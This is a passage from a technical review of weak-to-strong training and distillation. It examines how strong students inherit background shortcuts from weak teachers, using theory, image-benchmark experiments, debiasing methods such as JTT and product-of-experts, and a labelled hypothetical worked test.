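A line fitted to scattered points is most reliable near their middle and less reliable further out. The teacher has in effect fitted such a line for each core feature, describing how that feature's weight changes with the group features. The true lines are flat because the weights are the same in both groups, but a teacher with limited data will fit lines that tilt slightly.

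A student that cannot detect the teacher's group features cannot reproduce the tilt. It learns the average weight over the transfer set, which is the height of the teacher's line at the set's average position. If the transfer set has the same minority share as the teacher's training data, the teacher's line is most accurate at this point. Adding minority examples moves the average toward a region where the teacher had little data, so the student learns a less accurate weight for every example, including majority examples.

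This student makes equally large errors on both groups, regardless of the teacher's training data. Liu and colleagues point out that such a student counts as fair by the usual comparison of group errors even when a biased teacher has made it less accurate. In the example, balancing the transfer set would triple the error in both groups and leave the gap between them at zero.

When the teacher and student have more in common, the student can pick up some of the teacher's bias, and it helps if the transfer set also resembles the test set. In one set of calculations with a teacher minority share of 0.1 and a balanced test set, the best minority share for the transfer set rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the student's features separated the groups more strongly. Greater overlap between the models' group features also reduced the student's gain, which fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain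 more from teachers unlike themselves.

### The failure case and an error in the derivation

Liu and colleagues also give a case in which the student does worse than its teacher, however large the transfer set. The teacher's minority share is 0.4, the transfer set's is 0.1, the test is balanced, and the models' group features do not overlap. Writing $s$ for the group separation, the formulas give

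$$\text{teacher} = p_T + 0.01s, \qquad \text{student} = 1 + 0.09s.$$

The student loses when $0.08s > p_T - 1$, or $s > 12.5\,(p_T-1)$. With three group dimensions, that means a separation above 25.

However, the derivation contains a mistake that affects this result. The group indicator $g$ is 1 for a minority example and 0 otherwise, so the average of $g^2$ is the minority share, $\eta$, but the paper's covariance matrix has $\eta^2$. The mistake makes the teacher's errors in the first example inconsistent. The formula gives an error of 3.025 on the majority and 12.025 on the minority. A balanced test is half of each, so its error should be their average, 7.525, but the formula gives 5.025.

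In terms of the fitted line, the paper counts only the spread of the data within each group. The distance between the groups spreads the data too, and a wider spread holds the line steadier. Replacing $\eta^2$ with $\eta$ and repeating the derivation, for a student whose features carry no information about the group, gives

$$\text{teacher} = p_T + \frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)(1-2\eta_\ell)\,s}{1+\eta_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)\,s}, \qquad \text{student} = 1 + \frac{(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\, s}{1+\eta_\ell(1-\eta_\ell)\,s}.$$

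The table compares the two versions for a teacher with three group dimensions and a balanced test:

| Setting | Model | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's share 0.05, separation 10 | Teacher | 5.03 | 5.75 |
| | Student, transfer share 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Student, transfer share 0.5 | 3.03 | 2.37 |
| Teacher's share 0.4, separation 30 | Teacher | 3.30 | 3.07 |
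| | Student, transfer share 0.1 | 3.70 | 1.33 |

The warning about balancing still holds after the correction, since the student does best when its transfer set has the same minority share as the teacher's training data. But the correction removes the failure case. The student's advantage there becomes $p_T - 1 - 0.07s/(1+0.24s)$, which is always positive because $p_T$ is at least 2 and the last term never exceeds 0.3. This kind of student also has a positive advantage on a balanced test for any other minority shares up to one half.

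The correction also changes the result for a student with a balanced transfer set. In the published version, the student keeps all of the teacher's group-related error (2.025) and beats the teacher only by removing noise. In the corrected version, it keeps exactly half of that error (1.37 of 2.75).

Liu and colleagues report that their simulations agree with the published formulas. If so, the simulated group features probably did not form the two separate clusters that the model's definition requires. Both versions of the formulas are approximations that are most accurate when the teacher has many more labels than coefficients, because least-squares error rises faster than they predict as the number of labels approaches the number of coefficients.

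### Errors that more labels would remove

In this theory, a student trained on unlimited inputs with true labels (the clean-label baseline) would have zero error, so any error the student does have is inherited from its teacher. But the teacher's own error comes only from having too few labels. With 100 core features and a noise variance of 1, the unit of error is 0.05 when the teacher has 2,000 labels, and a student trained on the balanced transfer set has an error of about 0.12. When the teacher has 20,000 labels, the student's error falls to about 0.012.

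Liu and colleagues prove that a teacher with unlimited labels learns the true function exactly, whatever the minority share. Even if that share were zero, so that the teacher had seen cows only in pastures, it would still recognize a cow in a desert. This is because the teacher can represent the core features exactly, and the background adds no information about the label once a model has those features.

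In practice, a weak teacher may have poor features for the animal itself, so the background remains useful to it no matter how many labels it gets. By Li and Cai's rule, a student would keep whatever part of this lasting error it could represent. Liu and colleagues' formulas describe a milder problem, in which a teacher with little data misjudges the minority in partly accidental ways, so they are not a good guide to how much of a lasting shortcut a student will inherit.

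### Experiments on four image datasets

The experiments used real images, so the teachers' errors did not have to follow the theory's assumptions. The datasets were Waterbirds, ImageNet-9, BFFHQ and BG-COCO. BFFHQ contains faces, most of them young women or old men. In BG-COCO, which Liu and colleagues made, cats appear mostly in living rooms and dining rooms, and dogs mostly in parks. In the original training data, the minority share was 5% for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% for BFFHQ, and zero for ImageNet-9, where every background came from an image of the same class.

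They used five pretrained image models: ResNet-18, a small CLIP model, ConvNeXt-L (a large convolutional network), and two transformers trained on unlabeled images, DINOv2 and MAE. They froze each model's features and trained only a final classification layer, which keeps the experiments close to the theory. The five models formed ten pairs per dataset. The more accurate model in each pair served as the student, so the "strong" model was not always the larger one. For example, CLIP taught DINOv2 on Waterbirds but was its student on BFFHQ.

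For each pair, they kept the teacher's data fixed and raised the minority share in the transfer set without changing the set's size. All test sets were balanced. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the direction the theory predicts. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher data: average gain rose | Worst-group gain rose | Skewed teacher data: average gain fell | Worst-group gain fell |
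|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

When the teacher had learned from balanced data, more counterexamples in the transfer set improved the student's average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases and its worst-group accuracy in 29 of 30. Almost any theory would predict this, because such a teacher labels counterexamples fairly well and the student needs to see some.

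The results with skewed teacher data are more informative. Gain fell in 32 of 40 cases on average accuracy and 22 of 30 on worst-group accuracy. Since the teacher and the test set stayed the same, a falling gain means the student became less accurate. A developer who tried to protect a student by collecting more images of waterbirds on land would usually have made it worse at recognizing them. The cases are not fully independent, because each model appears in four of the ten pairs.

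However, students were not usually worse than their teachers. When the transfer set was as skewed as the teacher's data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets. The effects were moderate, with gains averaged over the ten pairs mostly between about −4 and +6 percentage points for average accuracy and within about 10 points of zero for the worst group.

The results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that balancing the transfer set gives the student more wrong labels. Suppose a teacher mislabels 5% of majority examples and 40% of minority examples, which are the counterexamples to the shortcut. In a transfer set of 1,000 images with a 5% minority share, it would make about 68 mistakes, 20 of them on counterexamples. In a balanced set of the same size, it would make 225 mistakes, 200 of them on counterexamples. The student would also get 300 correctly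 labeled counterexamples instead of 30, but the experiments suggest that the extra wrong labels usually did more harm than the extra correct ones did good.

The two explanations differ on whether more labels would help. If the problem is estimation error, training the teacher on more labels should eventually fix it, even if those labels are just as skewed. If the problem is that the teacher's features favor the background, more labels of the same kind may do little.

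### Beating the teacher while keeping its shortcut

A student can outperform its teacher on the worst group and still have inherited much of the teacher's shortcut. Liu and colleagues report most of their results as gains over the teacher, without the clean-label baseline that would measure how much of the shortcut a student inherited. They do plot absolute worst-group accuracy for one pair of models per dataset, which gives some indication.

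The table shows the approximate ranges of those plots, in percent. Each range covers the teacher, its ordinary student and a version of the student retrained on its most confident examples.

| Dataset | Teacher and student | Skewed teacher data, balanced transfer set | Balanced teacher data, skewed transfer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP, DINOv2 | 40–80 | 70–90 |
| BG-COCO | CLIP, DINOv2 | 50–90 | 80–95 |
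| BFFHQ | DINOv2, CLIP | 30–60 | 80–93 |

Worst-group accuracy was much lower when the skew was in the teacher's data than when it was in the transfer set. On BFFHQ, the two ranges did not overlap. The amount of data cannot explain this, because the BFFHQ plots include similar sizes in both settings, with about 3,000 labeled examples for the teacher and about 3,000 images for the student. The main difference is whether the shortcut was in the teacher's data or the student's.

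This allows a rough estimate of the missing baseline. With true labels and a balanced transfer set, the BFFHQ student should reach at least 80% accuracy on its worst group, since it did so with a teacher's imperfect labels and a transfer set with very few minority examples. With the skewed teacher's labels, it reached about 60% at most. If this assumption is right, the skewed teacher's labels lowered the student's worst-group accuracy by about 20 points or more.

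This is the best available evidence that strong students inherit shortcuts from weak teachers, though it is indirect. Some of the loss may come from label errors that had nothing to do with gender. To check, an experimenter could train another copy of the student on labels with as many errors in each class as the teacher's, but spread evenly over the majority and minority groups. If that copy did clearly better on the minority group, the difference would be due to the shortcut.

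Frozen features also limit the result, because these students could only reweight features they already had. Full fine-tuning would let a student develop better features for the core task, but also new ones that match its teacher's mistakes, so it could either reduce or increase shortcut inheritance.

### Related tests

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), trained students on a weak teacher's labels for inputs from a different distribution than the teacher's training data. In a test on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise to photographs, the student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. Students can therefore do worse than their teachers in practice when the teacher labels unfamiliar inputs, even though the failure case in Liu and colleagues' theory depends on a mistake. But blur,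 unlike a shortcut, makes an image harder to read without pointing to a particular wrong label, so the result doesn't show which errors students copy.

*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested whether distillation makes a student rely more on a visible shortcut and found no increase. The measured effect was −0.032, slightly in the opposite direction. A shortcut-reliant teacher did make its student slightly more overconfident, raising the student's calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) by 0.0086.

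The traffic study also shows why a control student matters. Every student's scores resembled one teacher's more than the other's, including those of a control student that had learned from neither (correlations of 0.749 and 0.707). Without this control, the experimenters could have mistaken an existing resemblance for an effect of distillation.

The study's negative result on shortcuts may not apply to other training settings. Distillation softens the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them, and a temperature setting controls how much. The study found that temperature determined how much teacher-specific information reached the student, and the temperature chosen for the best accuracy passed on none. A different temperature might also have passed on the shortcut.

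In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), the shortcut was in the student's training data. Students learned part of a larger teacher's task from images with artificially added cues. Simple distillation methods left students with nearly random accuracy on test data, while SubDistill kept accuracy high. The paper concludes that a student should match its teacher's overall way of making predictions as well as its answers. That is good advice when the teacher ignores the cue, but if a weak teacher follows the cue, closer matching would more likely pass the shortcut on.

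For language models, there is a mathematical argument about how a shortcut could pass from teacher to student. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) divides a teacher's probabilities $q$ for an example into a part $c$ that stays the same when the surroundings change and a spurious part $s$ that varies with them. In distillation, the training signal for the student's raw scores is proportional to the difference between the student's probabilities $p$ and the teacher's:

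$$p - q = (p - c) - s.$$

The spurious part therefore enters the student's training signal in full. Suppose a teacher gives a duck a 0.95 probability of being a waterbird when the background is a lake and 0.60 when it is a lawn. If the stable part is the average, 0.775, then the spurious part is +0.175 on the lake and −0.175 on the lawn. A student that sees the duck equally often on both backgrounds would learn to predict the average if it could not distinguish them, but if it can, learning the difference lowers its training loss. The equation describes only the training signal, so whether the student relies on the shortcut after training still has to be measured.

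No published experiment appears to have measured whether strong language models inherit shortcuts from weak teachers in weak-to-strong training. In particular, no study seems to have trained a strong model on labels from a teacher that follows the word-overlap shortcut and then evaluated it on HANS or a similar test. Shortcut inheritance also seems not to have been tested directly in fully fine-tuned strong students, for either language or images.

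Bandel and colleagues have already measured two of the three scores such a test requires. After six epochs of training on true labels, BERT base got 43.5% of the lexical-overlap counterexamples right and RoBERTa large got 92.4%. BERT base could be the teacher, and RoBERTa large's score would be an approximate clean-label baseline. The third score would come from a RoBERTa large student trained on BERT base's labels. If that student scored 70%, it would have beaten its teacher by 26.5 points and still have inherited up to 22.4 points of extra error.

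## Finding and correcting shortcut errors in weak labels

Reweighting and group DRO can correct a shortcut when every training example is annotated with the cue, but these annotations are usually unavailable. Without them, a weak model's errors might still help locate the examples where its shortcut fails, because the errors concentrate there. However, recognizing those errors requires true labels, which a weak-to-strong student lacks.

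### Weak models as detectors

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, used a simple model to look for counterexamples. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, on MNLI for five epochs and checked its answers after each one. They called an example forgettable if the model got it right and later got it wrong, or never got it right. About 63,000 of the 393,000 training pairs were forgettable.

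These pairs went against two known shortcuts, although nobody had told the model about either. In MNLI as a whole, word overlap averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words. Among the forgettable pairs, it averaged 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for other pairs. The hypothesis contains a word such as "not" or "never" in 31.5% of all contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%.

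Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT base on all of MNLI, and for three more epochs on only the forgettable pairs. Its average accuracy on HANS rose 7.6 points, from 62.9% to 70.5%, and the best of five runs gained 8.4 points. Extra training on the same number of random pairs raised accuracy only to 63.6%, so the gain depended on the choice of examples. The same method raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8% but lowered accuracy on QQP by about 2 points.

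Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a weak model's errors in a different way. Their detector was TinyBERT, a model with 4 million parameters. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it got 99.8% of the HANS entailments right and 0.4% of the counterexamples, so it followed the overlap shortcut almost perfectly. They froze this model and trained BERT base so that the product of the two models' probabilities gave the right answer:

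$$p_{\text{combined}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.95 for a pair that is not an entailment. If the main model gives "non-entailment" a probability of 0.8, the combination still gives "entailment" about 0.83. Training therefore keeps raising the main model's probability for "non-entailment" until it outweighs the weak model's error. Where the weak model is confident and correct, the combination is correct even if the main model gives both labels equal probability, so the main model learns little from that pair. After training, only the main model makes predictions.

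Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained the weak and main models together. All three studies used BERT base as the main model, and the table gives its accuracy in percent with and without the method:

| Study | Weak model | HANS without | HANS with | MNLI without | MNLI with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Bag of words | 62.9 | 70.5 | 84.4 | 83.1 |
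| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT | 62.4 | 68.8 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Clark and colleagues | Modified Decomposable Attention | 61.0 | 64.4 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

The gains are moderate, and part of them comes from a change in the model's default answer. In Sanh and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on counterexamples rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while accuracy on the HANS entailments fell from 98.1% to 81.1%.

The detector also has to be too weak to learn much of the real task. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a version of BERT ten times its size, the main model got 97% of the HANS counterexamples right but only 3% of the entailments, and its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%. The larger detector had learned much of the real task, so the main model had little left to learn except to contradict it. Clark and colleagues had the same trouble when they trained their weak models separately and froze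 them. The main model always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance. Training the weak and main models together, with a constraint that discouraged them from using the same information, avoided this but brought a smaller gain.

Using a weak teacher to detect its own shortcut errors is a problem, because a teacher worth learning from has usually learned much more than the shortcut. Methods that use a list of the detector's errors seem to work with stronger detectors than methods that multiply the detector's probabilities by the main model's. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base further on the pairs it had itself forgotten during training, its HANS accuracy still rose by 6 points.

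### How pure the error sets are

Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 of TinyBERT's most confident training errors by hand. In 43% of them, the model had predicted "contradiction" and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" and the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. So 86% of these errors fit one of the two known shortcuts. That figure probably overstates how well the method finds shortcut errors, since it covers only the most confident errors, and long sentences can easily share five words by chance.

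Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured purity for a whole error set. Their method, JTT, has two stages. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data with extra copies of those examples. The table, in percent, shows how well the error sets captured the group on which ordinary training did worst, and the resulting worst-group accuracy:

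| Dataset | Group's share of training data | Group's share of error set | Part of group found | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2 | 19.1 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 9.4 | 94.7 | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MNLI (negation) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 7.8 | 96.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The error sets contained most of the worst group but also many other examples. These figures and the group sizes in Waterbirds imply an error set of roughly 260 images. About 19% are waterbirds on land and 27% are landbirds on water, so a little under half are counterexamples. Another 53% are waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. The error set also misses about half of the 240 counterexamples in the training data, and most of the missed ones are landbirds on water.

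Some of the impurity was useful. When the experimenters removed waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They suggest that the ordinary model gets these birds wrong because fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds, and that extra copies also correct this imbalance. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups matters much more than which images represent them.

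*Learning from Failure* (2020) avoids a fixed error set. It relies on the observation that networks first learn the examples that fit the shortcut and only later the exceptions. It trains two models at once, a deliberately biased one with loss $\ell_B$ and a main one with loss $\ell_D$, and gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}.$$

If the main model gives the right label a probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.77 when the biased model gives that label 0.1, and falls to 0.07 when the biased model gives it 0.95 instead. In tests by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA, better than ordinary training but below JTT.

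All of these results relied on some group labels. JTT's developers chose its settings using a validation set in which every example had a group label. When they chose by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%. A small labeled set can be enough, as 119 validation images gave 86.9%, but half that number gave only 76.0%. Labeling those images still requires knowing what the shortcut is.

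### Detection without true labels

All these methods compare a model's answers with true labels. Sanh and colleagues say so when they contrast their method with distillation, where a student imitates its teacher and needs no true labels. A weak-to-strong transfer set has only the teacher's answers, so a teacher's error looks the same as a correct label.

A developer could run the same methods with weak labels in place of true ones. In the earlier example of 500 waterbirds, the teacher mislabels 23.75 of the 475 on water and 10 of the 25 on land. Suppose the detector uses only the background. It then disagrees with the weak labels on 38.75 photographs, made up of the 15 waterbirds on land that the teacher labeled correctly and the 23.75 on water that the teacher mislabeled. The 10 mislabeled waterbirds on land do not enter the error set, because their labels agree with the background.

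Suppose each photograph in that set is then counted ten times in training. On land, correct labels outweigh wrong ones by 15 to 1, which should help the student with counterexamples. On water, however, wrong labels make up 34% of the total weight instead of 5%. The method helps the minority group but adds label noise to the majority, and a developer without true labels has no good way to choose a smaller weight.

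The data that trained the teacher does have true labels, so a developer could apply JTT or a similar method there to produce a teacher that relies less on the shortcut. This would address the problem where it seems to do the most harm, since skewed teacher data lowered worst-group accuracy more than a skewed transfer set did. Like the method in *Residual-as-Teacher*, it can work only if the teacher is able to detect the core feature.

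### Retraining on the student's most confident examples

Liu, Dong and Lei propose a remedy that needs neither true labels nor group labels in the transfer set:

1. Fine-tune the student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Rank the transfer set by how confident the student is, and keep a top fraction.
3. Retrain the student on the weak labels for that fraction, using generalized cross-entropy.

If the student gives the weak label a probability of $p$, the loss in the last step is

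$$L_{\mathrm{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\ln p$. Differentiating both shows what $q$ does:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{GCE}} = p^{\,q}\, \nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

Labels that the student finds unlikely have less effect on its training, because each example's usual influence is multiplied by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the student assigns to the label. With $q = 0.7$, a label given 90% probability keeps 93% of its influence, while one given 10% keeps only 20%.

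Discounting labels that the student strongly disagrees with helps when the student is right and the label is wrong. But a student that relies on the background will also strongly disagree with a correct label for a duck on a lawn, and the loss will discount that label too. *Learning from Failure* uses the same loss because this effect makes its biased model more biased. Liu, Dong and Lei argue that the loss has a different role in their method, because they apply it to weak labels and only to examples on which the student is confident.

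They tested the remedy in two situations, one where the teacher's data was balanced and the transfer set skewed, and one with the reverse. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and situation. In the other three, the teacher's data was skewed. Worst-group accuracy rose by a relative 21% on Waterbirds, 8% on BG-COCO and 4% on BFFHQ. A relative rise of 21% would take a student from 50% to about 60.5%. On Waterbirds, the gain was 32% when the teacher's data was skewed and 10% when it was balanced. The remedy's relative gain in worst-group accuracy on that dataset was 3 to 4 percentage points larger than that of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

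To separate the two parts of the method, Liu, Dong and Lei removed each in turn. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each part added:

| Dataset | Teacher's data | Confidence selection | Generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds | Skewed | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| BFFHQ | Balanced | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| BFFHQ | Skewed | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| BG-COCO | Balanced | 6.3 | 3.8 |
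| BG-COCO | Skewed | 5.4 | 1.5 |

With a skewed teacher, most of the benefit came from selecting the student's most confident examples. In the model pairs that Liu, Dong and Lei plotted, these examples were almost all from the majority group, and nearly all had correct weak labels. Selection therefore removed the counterexamples, along with the teacher's errors on them. This fits their finding that students of a skewed teacher did worse as the transfer set became more balanced.

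But as with Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filtered labels, the remaining examples fit either rule. If the student then does better on counterexamples, its pretrained features must already have favored the bird. A student whose features favored the background would be most confident where the background was clearest, and retraining could strengthen the shortcut. The four datasets were also chosen to be fairly close to the models' pretraining data, which makes good features for the core task more likely.

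The remedy may also need more information than weak labels provide. Liu, Dong and Lei searched over several values of $q$ and of the fraction to keep, and the validation data they describe comes from the balanced, correctly labeled test split. A developer with only weak labels to guide the choice might pick worse settings, as happened with JTT.

Burns and colleagues had tried generalized cross-entropy in their weak-to-strong experiments and found no improvement over the ordinary loss. They also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, but not when accuracy reached 70% to 80%. These results don't directly contradict the newer ones, because Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models, judged them by average accuracy, and selected examples by the teacher's confidence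 instead of the student's. Their results still suggest that the loss alone does not always correct errors in weak labels.

### Which inputs deserve a true label

Random sampling is a poor way to find counterexamples when a developer can get only a few hundred true labels. A random sample of 100 Waterbirds training images has a 31% chance of containing no waterbirds on land, and a sample of 200 has a 10% chance. A developer would have to label about 2,100 random images to collect 25 of these birds, but only about 130 images from a set with the same share of them as JTT's error set.

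A student agrees with its teacher on the errors it inherits, so checking where the two disagree does not find those errors. Most disagreements are teacher errors the student has already corrected or new mistakes of its own. Checking labels where the teacher has low confidence also misses inherited errors if an image's background has made the teacher confidently wrong.

Inputs on which weak-label training changed the student's answer are better candidates. Many strong models can attempt a task from a prompt before fine-tuning, so we can compare their answers before and after. If a model calls a duck on a lawn a waterbird before training and a landbird after, the weak labels may have taught it the shortcut. Some changes will be corrections, and checking the true label distinguishes these from errors. This method would miss shortcuts the student learned in pretraining, but those were not inherited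 from the teacher.

When someone does know the cue, a small number of group labels can be used to predict the rest. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that trains a model on a small set of group labels, uses it to predict the groups of the remaining examples, and then applies group DRO. In a transfer set, a background classifier could pick out every image with a forest in it. People would still have to identify which of those show waterbirds, because that is what the teacher gets wrong, but they would have far fewer images to check.

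### Retraining only the last layer

A few balanced, correctly labeled examples can be enough to correct a student if its features already separate bird from background. Developers can then retrain only the final layer, which sets how much each feature counts. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the feature extractor on one part of the training data and retrains the classification layers on the other. The method compared well with group DRO and JTT, whether group labels were available for the training data or only for validation. Using separate data makes sense if a large network has memorized the counterexamples in its training data, because retraining the final layer on those same examples would leave few errors to correct.

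A small calculation shows how much the final layer can change. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $a$ be 1 for water and −1 for land. The network's bird feature is $z = y + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 0.5, and its background feature is exactly $a$. If the average of $ya$ over the training data is $r$, fitting a final layer to true labels by least squares gives

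$$w_z = \frac{1-r^2}{1-r^2+0.5}, \qquad w_a = \frac{0.5\,r}{1-r^2+0.5}.$$

When the background matches the bird in 95% of the examples, $r$ is 0.9. In balanced data, $r$ is 0.

| Data for the final layer | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Errors where they match | Errors on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% matching | 0.28 | 0.65 | almost 0% | 97% |
| Balanced | 0.67 | 0 | 8% | 8% |

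Both rows use the same features, and all labels are correct. Balancing the data for this one layer reduces the error rate on counterexamples from 97% to 8%. It also lowers accuracy from about 95% to 92% on ordinary data, where 95% of examples match. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore prefer the model that fails on counterexamples.

Balanced data helps here because the labels are correct. If the labels came from a teacher that follows the background, training would push the final layer to put weight on the background again, even if the groups were perfectly balanced. Retraining the last layer also can't add a core feature that is missing from the representation. If the noise in $z$ were much larger, the balanced layer would have a similar error rate in every group, but that rate would be high.

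### What a few true labels can settle

Li and Cai prove that comparing several weak teachers' answers on unlabeled data, even an unlimited amount, does not in general reveal which teacher's shortcut does the least damage. If every teacher relies on the background to the same extent, their answers look the same as they would if the background really did help determine the label.

Their proof uses two possible worlds. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each worth 1 or −1. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. There are two teachers:

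$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

In world A, the truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$, and in world B it is $-(\tfrac12 u + v)$. The inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are the same in both worlds. Working out the squared errors gives:

| World | Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
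| B | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

Teacher 1 is the better choice in world A and teacher 2 in world B. In both worlds the better teacher has the negative gain, so choosing the teacher that a student improves on most would give the worse student. Mixing the two teachers' labels works best, with weights of 5/8 and 3/8 in world A and the reverse in world B. The right mixture gives a student error of 2, and the other world's mixture gives 3. Without true labels, the safest choice is an equal mixture, which gives an error of 2.25 in either world.

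A single true label without noise would settle the question, because the truth has opposite signs in the two worlds for every input. More generally, Li and Cai show that choosing a mixture of $m$ teachers requires at most $m-1$ unknown numbers about the truth, however many features the student has. If the true labels are 1 or −1 and the developer draws $n$ of them at random, the expected extra error from choosing an imperfect mixture is at most

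$$\frac{m-1}{n}.$$

With five teachers and 100 true labels, that is 0.04, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. This suggests that choosing between teachers takes far fewer labels than training the student.

However, the guarantee covers average squared error, and 0.04 is enough to hide complete failure on a group that makes up 1% of the data. Li and Cai also show that randomly chosen labels may never reach rare kinds of input, and that how much this matters depends on the size of the errors on those inputs. A developer who cares about counterexamples would have to find some and compare the candidate students on them directly. The theory also assumes that all teachers' labels pass through the same linear learner, and the experiments use only synthetic data.

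### A worked test for inheritance

To find out whether a correction is needed or has worked, a developer needs a test set with known counterexamples, a clean-label baseline, and a control student whose teacher has the same average accuracy as the original teacher but does not rely on the shortcut. The developer can make such a teacher by training it on balanced data and reducing the amount of data until its average accuracy matches.

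Here is an invented result for Waterbirds, with 500 waterbirds on land as the counterexamples. The averages assume that 5% of inputs are counterexamples, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Ordinary examples | Counterexamples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-following teacher | 95 | 60 | 93.3 |
| Its student | 97 | 72 | 95.8 |
| Control student | 97 | 86 | 96.5 |
| Clean-label baseline | 98 | 90 | 97.6 |

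The student outperforms its teacher on both kinds of example, with a PGR of 57%, but on counterexamples it is 18 points below the baseline. The control student is 4 points below the baseline, which is roughly the loss from learning from imperfect labels of any kind. The remaining 14 points are the best estimate of the loss from inheriting the teacher's shortcut.

The individual errors provide a further check. The teacher gets 200 of the 500 counterexamples wrong, the student 140 and the baseline 50. Suppose they divide as follows:

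| Counterexamples | Number | Student's errors | Baseline's errors | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrong | 200 | 115 | 35 | 80 |
| Teacher right | 300 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Of the student's 90 extra errors, 80 are on images the teacher also gets wrong. If the extra errors were unrelated to the teacher's, only about 36 would fall on those images.

The experimenter should train each student several times. With 500 test images, the 14-point difference has a sampling error of only about 2.5 points, but accuracy on counterexamples can vary much more between training runs. For Sanh and colleagues' ordinary BERT base, the standard deviation on the HANS counterexamples was about 6 points over six runs. If the students vary that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a 14-point difference could easily be luck. Training each student six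 times would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points.
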